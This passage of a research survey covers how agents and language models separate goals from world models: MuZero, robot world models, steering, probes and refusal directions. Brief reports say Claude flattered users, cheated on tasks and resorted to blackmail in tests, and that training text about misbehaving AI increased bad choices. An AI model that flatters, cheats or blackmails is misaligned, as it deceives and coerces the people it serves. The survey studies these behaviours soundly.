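Engineers often build agents, like the planning robot in the flat, with a separate world model, and can then give them a new goal without changing that model. But the two-way test also requires the world model to stay accurate after the goal changes, and it may not if training shaped its predictions around the old goal. Training can do this through what the model learns to predict or through the data it learns from.

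### Learning only what affects the reward

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, matched the company's earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero planned with the real rules of the game, whereas MuZero had to learn a model to plan with. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe how it works:

1. A network turns the current situation into a list of numbers, the inner state.
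2. Given an inner state and an action, the model predicts the next inner state and the immediate reward.
3. From any inner state, the network also estimates the total future reward, called the value, and suggests which action to take.

Training unrolls the model for several steps and corrects its predicted rewards, values and suggested actions. It never compares the predicted inner state with the next board or screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a model that is kept correct about value even if it is wrong about what the agent would observe.

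The theory behind this is called value equivalence. For an action a in situation s, a planner calculates

immediate reward + γ × (sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′))

where V(s′) is the value of ending up in s′ and γ is a discount for later rewards. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if this calculation, averaged over the actions each policy would take, gives the same answer with either model.

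Suppose the robot's right-hand door leads to the bedroom, but its model gives a 0.7 chance that it leads to the bathroom and a 0.3 chance that it leads to the bedroom. The robot's goal is to reach the kitchen, and both rooms have a value of 0.5 because they are equally good places to start from. Going right then has an expected value of 0.5 under the true model and also under the wrong one, since 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5. Training on value alone would never correct the mistake. If the goal changes to the bathroom, whose value rises to 1, the wrong model gives going right a value of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85, while the true value is still 0.5.

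The mistake is possible only because the set of value functions is so small. If the set included, for each room, a function that equals 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere, a model that was right about every action would have to get every probability right. A wide range of goals therefore requires an accurate model, much as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

### What MuZero's model got right

Christopher Grimm and others showed in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that a simplified version of MuZero's training would make its model value-equivalent if the training error fell to zero. Jinke He and colleagues tested how close real agents come to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control problems, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each learned model predicted with the rewards the same actions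 earned.

The models were very accurate a step or two ahead when the agent followed its usual policy, but their errors grew with the number of steps. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft problems, models from early in training were very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that its network suggests. When He and colleagues removed these suggestions, planning with the learned model partly worked in the pole task but failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. The suggestions therefore both saved time and kept the search among actions whose outcomes the model could predict.

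The study changed the policy but never the reward, so it doesn't test what happens when MuZero gets a new goal. Its results could come from the narrow data rather than value equivalence, since a model trained to predict the whole screen would also have seen few unusual actions.

Later systems rely less on reward to train their models. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, also trains its predicted inner states to match the ones it computes from later observations. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) points out that TD-MPC2, a system for robot control, still learns its inner states together with the objective it plans for. But many recent robot models learn to predict images, or general features of images, without reward, so any goal they carry has to come from their data.

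### Data from a single purpose

Suppose we train a model on recordings of a robot whose goal is always to reach the kitchen. From the hall, it always goes left. The model could learn that going left leads to the kitchen, or just that the kitchen comes after the hall. Both fit the recordings perfectly, but a model that learned only the order of the rooms would also predict the kitchen if a planner used it to evaluate going right.

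Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, state this generally. If every action in the data comes from a policy π, a model that ignores the action can still make no errors by predicting

predicted next situation = T(s, π(s))

where T is the true effect of an action. Like the successor representation, such a model seems to describe the world but has the old policy built into it. Good predictions on more data from the same policy can't rule this out.

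The benchmark tests models on new goals. In Push-T, one of its four training tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a target position. In the training data, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. One of the new goals, Avoid-T, is to reach a corner without touching the block, which requires only ordinary movement.

AnyGoal has eight such variants. Four require no contact with an object:

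- **TR-Route**, based on moving between two rooms through a gap, requires a triangular route instead.
- **Avoid-T** is the corner task.
- **Avoid-Peg**, based on putting a peg into a slot, requires a robot arm to move round the box without touching the peg.
- **Cube-Hop**, based on picking up and placing a cube, requires the gripper to move between points and turn, leaving the cube alone.

The other four require contact. Stack-T and Anti-goal have the agent place the block the opposite way round or push it away from the target. Extract-Peg reverses the insertion, and Cube-Diagonal requires the gripper to hold the cube by opposite edges.

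The researchers checked that the variants were unfamiliar only in their combinations. For each position, angle and type of action, they tested whether the variant's values fell within the training range, were close enough to the training average, and lay where the training data were dense enough. Every variant passed these tests. They also tested whole combinations by measuring how often the training data contained the same action in the same situation.

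Nam and colleagues tested five models that work from images. LeWorldModel, the Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict features of the next image, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the image itself. They also trained three models that received the true positions and angles of everything relevant, so that their errors couldn't come from misreading an image. The same planner used each model to search 25 steps ahead for actions that would reach a given situation 25 steps away.

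The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four of the image models and one of the models with true positions. The training tasks are in bold.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two rooms** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
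| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 71 |
| Anti-goal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 81 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 17 |
| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 19 |

IRASim is hard to assess because it succeeded in only 5% of attempts at Push-T, the task it had trained on.

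### Where the old goal shows

The model with true positions did at least as well on all four variants without contact as on its training tasks. It had learned how actions move an agent through open space, even though its data came from agents with one purpose. This is evidence against fusion, because the model was still good enough to plan with after the goal changed. But the model did worse on all four variants with contact, especially Extract-Peg.

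Nam and colleagues suggest why. In open space, the agent's next position depends only on its current position and its action, and the training data covered both. When the agent pushes a block, the result depends on the combination of the agent's position, the block's angle and the direction of the push, and a new goal may require combinations that were not in the training data. But contact tasks may also be harder in themselves, so comparing these models with ones trained on data from the new task would help.

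The image models can also fail because a new combination of familiar positions can produce an unfamiliar picture. But LeWorldModel's drop from 85% to 27% on Avoid-T is what we would expect from a model that partly ignores the action. To test this directly, the researchers kept the situation fixed, replaced the real action with a range of others, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less where the training policy had been most predictable. This fits the explanation, though a model that responds weakly to actions may still predict correctly.

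The Sensorimotor World Model's success rate stayed at 85% on Avoid-T. Its network is much like LeWorldModel's, but its training also required it to infer the action taken between two successive inner states, so it couldn't discard the effects of actions. It also received only the current image, while LeWorldModel received three, which could have made the usual next move harder to predict. Either difference could explain the result on Avoid-T, but the model's success rate fell to 32% on Stack-T, so retaining the effects of actions wasn't enough to predict unfamiliar pushes.

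Prediction error alone is a misleading guide to how well a model will serve a new goal, which depends on whether the model can rank the actions that the goal makes relevant. On Avoid-T, LeWorldModel's error over five steps was only 1.4 times its error on Push-T, yet its success fell by more than half. On Cube-Hop, the Sensorimotor World Model's error was 84 times as large as on the training task, yet it succeeded slightly more often. On Stack-T, the error of the model with true positions rose 476-fold, but from only 0.000005.

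A planner can also fail when its model is perfect. Alrasheed and colleagues gave a planner the real simulator to predict with and had it look five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. The planner scored each action by how close it brought things to the target, but a good sequence of actions can start with a detour. AnyGoal mostly avoids this problem because its planner looks as far ahead as the goal.

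### Predicting the scene and the action together

In AnyGoal, the goal is outside the world model, but some recent robots use a single network to predict both what will happen and what the robot will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that this is possible because a policy and a world model can both be derived from one joint probability distribution over actions and observations. An inverse model, which works out the action from the observations before and after it, can be derived from the same distribution.

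Engineers call systems that combine these predictions world-action models. According to *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), some generate a video of the future and use a second module to turn it into actions, some generate the video and the actions together, and others use video prediction only to help train a policy.

DreamZero, from the chip company NVIDIA, generates both together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, write its prediction as

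P(video, actions | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | past, video)

If the instruction is to untie a shoelace, DreamZero predicts a video of the robot untying it, together with the movements that would produce that video. The video is both a forecast and the plan the robot follows. Most of DreamZero's failures came from mistakes in the video, which the robot then faithfully carried out. This is close to Millikan's account of intentions, in which the same content serves as both a prediction and a directive.

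The instruction remains separate, since a user can change it without retraining the network. But DreamZero's forecast depends on the instruction and not on a proposed action, so a planner can't use DreamZero to predict what would happen if the robot did something else.

DreamZero can still make progress on new tasks. Ye and colleagues compared it with vision-language-action models, which go straight from images and an instruction to movements. On ten tasks missing from DreamZero's training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it completed 39.5% of the steps on average, compared with 16.3% for the best of the other models. Those models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, perhaps because that was the most common goal in their training. Fusing the forecast with the plan seems to hurt performance on new tasks less than having no forecast.

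*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, describes a network that can do more kinds of prediction. Given a situation, it predicts an action, the resulting images and their value. It can also take the action as given and predict only the images and value, which lets it serve as a world model for planning. Its developers found that successful demonstrations didn't prepare it for this, because they included so few other actions. They trained a copy further on records of the network's own attempts, including failures, mostly as a world model and value function, and kept the original to choose actions.

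### Joint and modular robots on new tasks

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, compared Cosmos Policy with a system made of separate parts. In their system, a general vision-language model proposes a movement, a world model generates a video of the result, and the vision-language model uses the video to correct the plan and choose between similar movements. They also tested the system without its world model. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

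| System | Combined tasks | New layouts | New tasks | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Planner without a world model | 42 | 38 | 40 | 10 |
| Planner with a world model | 72 | 82 | 78 | 65 |

When Zhang and colleagues moved the objects, policies trained by imitation often reached for where an object used to be. On tasks that combined two familiar ones, they often finished the first half and then stopped, because no demonstration had included the transition between the two.

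Much of the modular system's lead came from the vision-language model, which easily beat Cosmos Policy without any world model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that joint prediction caused Cosmos Policy's weaker results, and it didn't include DreamZero. Comparing the two planners is fairer, and the world model added between 30 and 55 percentage points in that comparison. It must have stayed accurate enough to be useful for goals it hadn't trained on. For the real robot, the researchers trained it further on just ten attempts to put a can in a basket, all failures, and it could still generate accurate videos of successful placements.

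Zhang and colleagues also prove a result about when separation helps. A record of what an action does helps an agent plan for every task, while a demonstration helps only with the task it demonstrates. With K training episodes, the planner's shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, regardless of the number of tasks. In the worst case, an imitator must divide its episodes among the tasks. The planner outperforms the imitator only when there are enough tasks, and it must be able to recognise success on a new one. In the proof, the planner can also choose how to explore while it gathers data. A model trained on recordings of someone else's successes lacks this advantage, and AnyGoal shows how much that can matter.

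A world model can't make up for a policy that never generates useful actions. Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model to select among eight movements generated by a vision-language-action model. Success rose from 65% to 77% on the main tasks and from 25% to 49% on close variants, but stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or motions.

### Models that expect success

Most recordings of robots show them succeeding, and many world models seem to have learned to predict success. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot was supposed to fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a video of it lifting the carton cleanly. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven models on scene changes that make a robot's policy start to fail, and 95.2% of their responses understated the change in the policy's success rate.

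Such a model carries a trace of its demonstrators' goal, but the trace isn't a goal of the model's own. In some versions of predictive processing, optimistic predictions cause the body to move in ways that make them come true, whereas this model's optimistic predictions are just wrong and steer the robot only when a planner relies on them. A planner also makes the problem worse, because it searches for actions with good predicted results, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this search favours actions whose results the model overestimates.

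The obvious remedy is to train on data that include failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the movements partway through successful demonstrations and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. They then trained Cosmos Policy further on the results. The model had originally assigned a value above 0.5 to 80% of the action sequences that actually failed, while four retrained versions did so for between 30% and 43%. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a different model, whose average error in predicting policies' success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

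Xu and colleagues found that the kind of failure mattered by comparing their altered demonstrations with the same number of failures from the robot's ordinary attempts. After training on the altered demonstrations, the model's value estimates were 0.124 higher for successful actions than for failing ones, compared with 0.014 after training on ordinary failures. The AnyGoal argument would lead us to expect this difference, because an altered demonstration shows a different action in an otherwise familiar situation, so the model can't predict the result without taking the action into account.

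The improvement carried over only partly to other sets of tasks. On the set that the altered demonstrations came from, the chance that the model ranked a random success above a random failure rose from 50% to 74%. It rose to 63% and 59% on two other sets, and stayed at about 50% on a set of longer tasks. Some of the drop in optimism came from wrongly predicting failure more often. On the original set, the share of successful sequences that the model predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%.

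Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict and to act, so Xu and colleagues could also test whether correcting its predictions changed its behaviour. In one simulated kitchen, training on altered grasping demonstrations made its values more sensitive to changes in the action, but the robot opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Part of this drop may have come from training the network to imitate the failed movements. When the researchers excluded those movements from the imitation training, the robot still opened the drawer only 20 times, although it closed a pair of doors every time. With four times as much of the original retraining, it opened the drawer 26 times.

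## Do language models represent facts and directives separately?

The robot network Cosmos Policy can output either an action or a prediction of an action's result, and its developers decide which. A language model only outputs a prediction of the next word, and that prediction is also its action.

### A forecast that is also an act

A language model takes in a text and gives each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after some question, it will answer yes 70% of the time.

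The role of that 0.7 depends on the situation. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts text that already exists. If the next word in a document is "butter" and the model gave "margarine" a higher probability, the mistake is in the model, and the training procedure adjusts it. The prediction works like the detective's list in Anscombe's story. When the model writes a reply, there is no existing word to match and whatever the program picks becomes the text, so the prediction works more like the shopping list.

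Developers usually go on to reward some replies over others, which moves the probabilities away from what people would have written. The probabilities then forecast only what the model itself will write, and that forecast can't be wrong as long as the program follows them. But the hen's call can be false, and some neuroscientists think our limbs are moved by predictions that work only while they are false.

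A state close to the output therefore predicts a word and produces it almost by construction. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts it. The model converts only the last version into probabilities. In earlier layers, it could have one state for "this person has taken too much medicine" and another for "tell them to get help", or a single state that does both jobs.

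### What a model learns about AI systems

If a model's forecasts drive its behaviour, teaching it facts about how AI systems behave might change how it behaves. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and others tested this with invented chatbots. They trained existing language models on descriptions of the chatbots, for example that one called Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. When the researchers later asked a model to answer an English question as Pangolin, it could answer in German. This worked only if the training data described the chatbot in many different ways, and larger models did better.

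In 2026, Cameron Tice and others pretrained models from scratch on text that differed in how it discussed AI. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models choose bad behaviour more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant shrank these differences but did not remove them.

The results resemble Millikan's account of intentions, in which one content serves as both a plan and a prediction. "Pangolin answers in German" is similar, since it comes true because the model has learned it. But the sentence directs the model only when it is writing as Pangolin. If someone asked which chatbot would suit a German school, the model could in principle use the same sentence as an ordinary fact. A state that can be used in both ways isn't fused in the narrower sense.

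Nothing in the training gave the model a goal of speaking German, so a description alone seems to have changed what it did. But the model may have a separate, very general goal of writing what a given character would write, and combine it with the description in an ordinary practical inference. The experiments can't distinguish between these two accounts because they changed only the descriptions. One could try to change the goal instead, for example by training a model to write the opposite of what a named character would say, and then check whether it still answers questions about the character correctly.

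### Reading a state and changing it

To find out what a model represents before it reaches the output, researchers read its internal states and change them.

Researchers read a model's state with a probe, a simple decoder like the ones neuroscientists train on recordings of neurons. A probe might learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the model's internal numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If it does well on new texts, the model contains that information in a simple form.

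The usual way to change a state is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers v, called a direction, to the model's own:

new state = old state + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the push. Researchers can also use activation patching, which copies a state from the model's run on one text into its run on another. After either change, they look at what the model writes.

Relying on probes alone can mislead, because a probe can find information that plays no part in what the model does. Similarly, if a room's heating runs on a timer, a thermometer on the wall shows the temperature, but moving its needle won't turn the heating on.

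A probe that finds information inside a language model may have found something that was already in the text, rather than something the model computed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that simple counts of which words appear near each other roughly record which capital belongs to which country. They propose two safeguards. The probe must be too simple to compute the information itself, and an equally simple probe must fail to find the information in the raw input. They also treat interventions as a test of whether the state affects the output.

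Their definition requires only that the network represent the current state of the world. The network doesn't have to predict what an action would lead to, so it can meet the definition without having anything like the planning robot's P.

### Words that go in and words that come out

Researchers can look for states to read and change with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" drawn each time from a large set. People often name a feature after the subject of the texts that activate it, and then expect the feature to push the model towards that subject.

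Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested that expectation on two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They sampled 100 features from every layer, 6,800 in all. For each feature, they worked out the 20 tokens it would promote most if it acted directly on the output, then calculated two scores:

- **The input score** is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature which are also on its list of 20.
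- **The output score** measures what happens when the researchers greatly amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience,". It is roughly the probability the model then gives to the best-placed token on the list.

Three features from the smaller model show the range:

| Subject of the feature | Input score | Output score | What the model wrote when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school" over and over |
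| "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | A fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| "contact" | 0.87 | 0.22 | A sentence that kept repeating "lenses" |

The first feature seems to record that the word "primary" has just appeared. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. Most features scored high on one measure or neither, though a few, such as "contact", scored fairly high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both.

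The scores are too narrow to show that this is a division between describing and directing. Both use the same list of tokens, so a feature can score high on both only if it responds to the same words it promotes. A feature that worked like the hen's call, responding to signs of danger and promoting "run", would have an input score near zero and would count as a pure output feature, although it registered a condition and steered behaviour. The "hair" feature may be like this, since it must respond to something, perhaps to phrases that usually come before a mention of hair. The low scores in the middle layers are also hard to interpret, because a feature for an abstract fact or aim might not correspond to any short list of words.

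The study does show that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score above 0.9, the steered texts contained the intended words about twice as often. They also report a two- to threefold improvement over an earlier team's results on a public benchmark, but better selection explains only part of it. In one layer, the earlier team scored 0.14, while Arad and colleagues' repetition scored 0.39 without selection and 0.47 with it.

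*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports an even larger gap for features chosen by a coefficient calculated from their activity. The typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering with the feature. In 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the set-up, the effect went in the opposite direction.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A request's harmfulness is a fact about the request, and refusing is something the model does. Researchers found a direction inside models that controls refusal, and many assumed it also represented harmfulness.

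Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the refusal direction. When they pushed a model's state along the harmfulness direction, the model classified harmless requests as harmful. When they pushed along the refusal direction, the model tended to refuse without changing how it classified the request. In a summary for the forum LessWrong, they add that a model may classify a request as harmless and refuse it anyway. For example, it might refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill".

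"Harmful" is a thick concept, like Millikan's example of "rude". These models represent the description and the response that usually goes with it as different directions, and researchers can produce the response without the description. This result is better evidence of separation than a probe could give, because researchers changed one state and checked the other.

But refusing is a decision rather than an end goal, much like the thirsty person's desire to open the refrigerator. It comes from a judgement about the request and something that makes that judgement matter. If a model aims not to help people do harm, we should look for that aim in whatever connects the two directions.

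Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes part of such a connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that detect harm are separate from a feature for refusal, and they interact through attention, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text. The link between them could itself be a goal, without any state that represents a desired outcome. To replace the goal, an engineer would then have to change the link, as she had to rewrite rules in the cheaper robot.

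*HARC* (2026) also finds that harmfulness and refusal are separable, and presents a training method that ties them more closely together to make models safer. Recognising harm does little for safety if the model helps anyway. Separation makes a model easier to inspect or edit, but when a response should never vary, developers may prefer a representation closer to the hen's call, which describes and directs at once.

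### Emotions that register a situation and prepare a reply

The best candidates for states that both describe and direct come from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026). The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal states over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector, and they do not claim that the model feels anything.

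The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. The versions differed only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. The model had combined the number with the rest of the message, and the vector's activity reflected the danger.

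The vectors also predict the emotional tone of the reply. The researchers measured them at the end of the user's message and again at the last token before the reply. The second measurement correlated much more strongly with the reply's tone (0.87, compared with 0.59). The "loving" vector became more active at that point in every scenario they tried, including one in which the user had called the model's last answer useless.

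Steering with the vectors can affect the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, from earning someone's trust to helping to defraud elderly people, and used its answers to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. They then picked half of the activities and added an emotion vector wherever those activities appeared in the questions. The "blissful" vector raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been indifferent between two activities, a change of that size to one of them would make the model choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" vector. The researchers also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail in tests.

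These vectors resemble Gendler's aliefs without the feeling. It is less clear that each vector is a single state that both describes and directs. Sofroniew and colleagues call the early-middle layers "sensory" because they represent the emotion in the text so far, and the middle-late layers "action" layers because they represent the emotion relevant to what comes next. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, and the researchers found no sign of a vector that stays active throughout for the model's own character. The "terrified" vector may therefore describe a danger at one word and prepare a worried reply several words later, much as a mirror neuron serves different functions at different times.

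The preference experiment is also ambiguous in another way. Adding "hostile" to the words "format data into tables" could make the model want to do that less, which would be a change in something like a desire. But it could also change something like a belief, so that the model represents the task as hostile and turns it down because of preferences it already had. Telling these apart would require asking the model to describe the steered activity as well as to choose. The model also only stated its choices and never carried out any of the activities.

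### A map inside a language model

Engineers built world models into the robots and game-playing agents of the last section. A language model has no built-in world model, but a map may still form inside it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such a map in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and asked it to reach the goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes.

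The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

The model was less steady when a grid contained a key it didn't need. If a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal didn't always override this association. The useless key seems to work like an inviting chair, or like the label "sodium cyanide" on a bottle of sugar.

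To find the map, the researchers recorded the model's internal state just before it started to reason about its next move. They trained a probe to predict, from this state and the coordinates of one square, whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. They applied the probe to every square to draw the map that the state contained.

The probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% on medium-sized grids. A linear probe was right only 39% of the time, so the map isn't stored in the simplest form. The map was also imprecise. The probe located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

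The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. If the model uses this map to choose its moves, many of its mistakes come from misrepresenting the grid rather than from weakly pursuing the goal. Lu and colleagues described the same ambiguity in a robot that keeps going to the wrong room, and examining a system's internal representations is a sensible way to try to resolve it.

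The comparison is weaker than it first appears. About 87% of the model's moves fitted the real grid, more than fitted the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as optimal. Some of the 58% would also arise by chance, because on an open floor two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal.

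The accuracy of the map decoded from the model's state fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. A second decoder, trained to predict the model's next ten moves, improved from 42% to 66% on the first move but got worse at predicting five or more moves in a row. The state seems to begin mainly as a description of the grid and end mainly as an instruction for the next step. However, the model can still attend to the grid in its prompt, so the map may only have become harder to decode at the places the researchers examined.

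The researchers tried to change the map by copying in states from grids where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the states in one layer, at the tokens where the probe had read the map, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the states in all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the answer. The decoded map may therefore reflect the grid without influencing the moves, or the model may keep so many copies of the map that changing one makes no difference.

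The study also leaves open where the model represents the aim of reaching the goal square. The square's position is a fact about the grid, and the probe found it the same way it found the walls. The aim came from the prompt. One test would be to tell the model to stay as far from the goal square as possible and see whether the same map appears while the moves reverse.

### How far these methods reach

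Steering can fail when the push is too strong. The model that wrote "school" over and over was in a state that ordinary text would rarely, if ever, produce. If a strong push makes a model refuse, flatter or choose differently, it may have done so by disrupting something else. A weaker push is less likely to do this, but if it has no visible effect, it's hard to tell whether the push was too weak or the model doesn't use that direction.

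A full account of how a network computes its output would remove much of this uncertainty, because researchers could follow the path from a judgement to a decision. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, acknowledges that such an account has proven difficult and writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind.

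Part of the difficulty is that a network packs many functions into a limited number of dimensions. Two parts of a model can have a strong connection in its weights even if they are never active together, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Someone tracing the connections might therefore find a link from a fact to a decision, even though the model never uses that link.

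Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are tangled, and that people can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are active on few inputs and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. If this holds up, the relevant states will be much easier to find. But a neuron that fires at harmful requests and makes a refusal more likely could be a single state that both describes and directs, or it could be one step in an inference. A description of when it fires doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers would still have to change what the model aims at and test whether it recognises harm as well as before.

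## Will more capable AI systems separate goals from world models?

Measurements from current models may not hold for more capable ones, which could store knowledge and goals differently. Researchers disagree about whether the two will stay mixed or separate. Capable systems could also combine an explicit goal and a reusable world model with learned responses that use neither.

### Orthogonality and separability

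Writers on AI often approach the question through the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes two forms. In the weak form, for any goal an agent could work out how to pursue, some possible agent has that goal. In the strong form, such an agent need not be more complicated than pursuing the goal requires.

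Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble figuring out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, so it could be at least as good at answering them.

Both forms are about which agents could exist, and neither implies that an agent's goals are separable from its world model. An engineer could write the cheaper robot's rules for any room in the flat, so its modest intelligence is compatible with any of those goals, but she couldn't change the goal without rewriting the rules. According to Arbital, a particular design may also suit only some goals. For example, the theoretical agent AIXI-tl can only have goals about its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to give it the goal of creating diamonds in the world.

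Rejecting the strong form of the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that agents will mix their goals with their world models. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition will favour agents whose goals include being intelligent, keeping options open and learning about the world. Arbital answers that an agent that wanted only paperclips would do research anyway, because research leads to more paperclips. Whichever is right, the winning agents could still store their goals separately from what they know.

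### Goals made of concepts

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the obliqueness thesis as an alternative to strong orthogonality. In her view, agents have parts that change with further thought without converging, so they don't generally divide into beliefs that converge as intelligence increases and values that stay the same.

Her best argument concerns the concepts in which an agent expresses its goals. The planning robot's goal, U, equals 1 for the kitchen and 0 for anywhere else, so it depends on a world model that divides the flat into rooms. Suppose a better model divides the floor into small squares instead. If f(x) is the room that contains square x, the goal carries over easily:

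new U(x) = old U(f(x))

Every square in the kitchen gets 1. This works because the new model only adds detail to the old one. But suppose the better model groups places by what people do there instead of by room. People cook in the kitchen but make tea in the bedroom, where they keep the kettle. The old goal doesn't settle whether "places for preparing food and drink" should get 1, so whoever decides is choosing part of the new goal. Taylor thinks major advances in understanding, such as the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's, are more like this case.

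The argument shows that a deep enough change in a world model can force a change in the goal. Ordinary learning needn't, since the robot can discover that a door sticks without revising what it means by "kitchen". An agent can also keep old concepts alongside new ones. A physicist who knows that a table is mostly empty space can still want to put a plate on it. Once the robot has a goal in its new concepts, an engineer may again be able to replace that goal without changing the robot's predictions. Goals that shift during occasional deep revisions would be a serious problem for anyone trying to fix them in advance, but they could still be separable from the world model between revisions.

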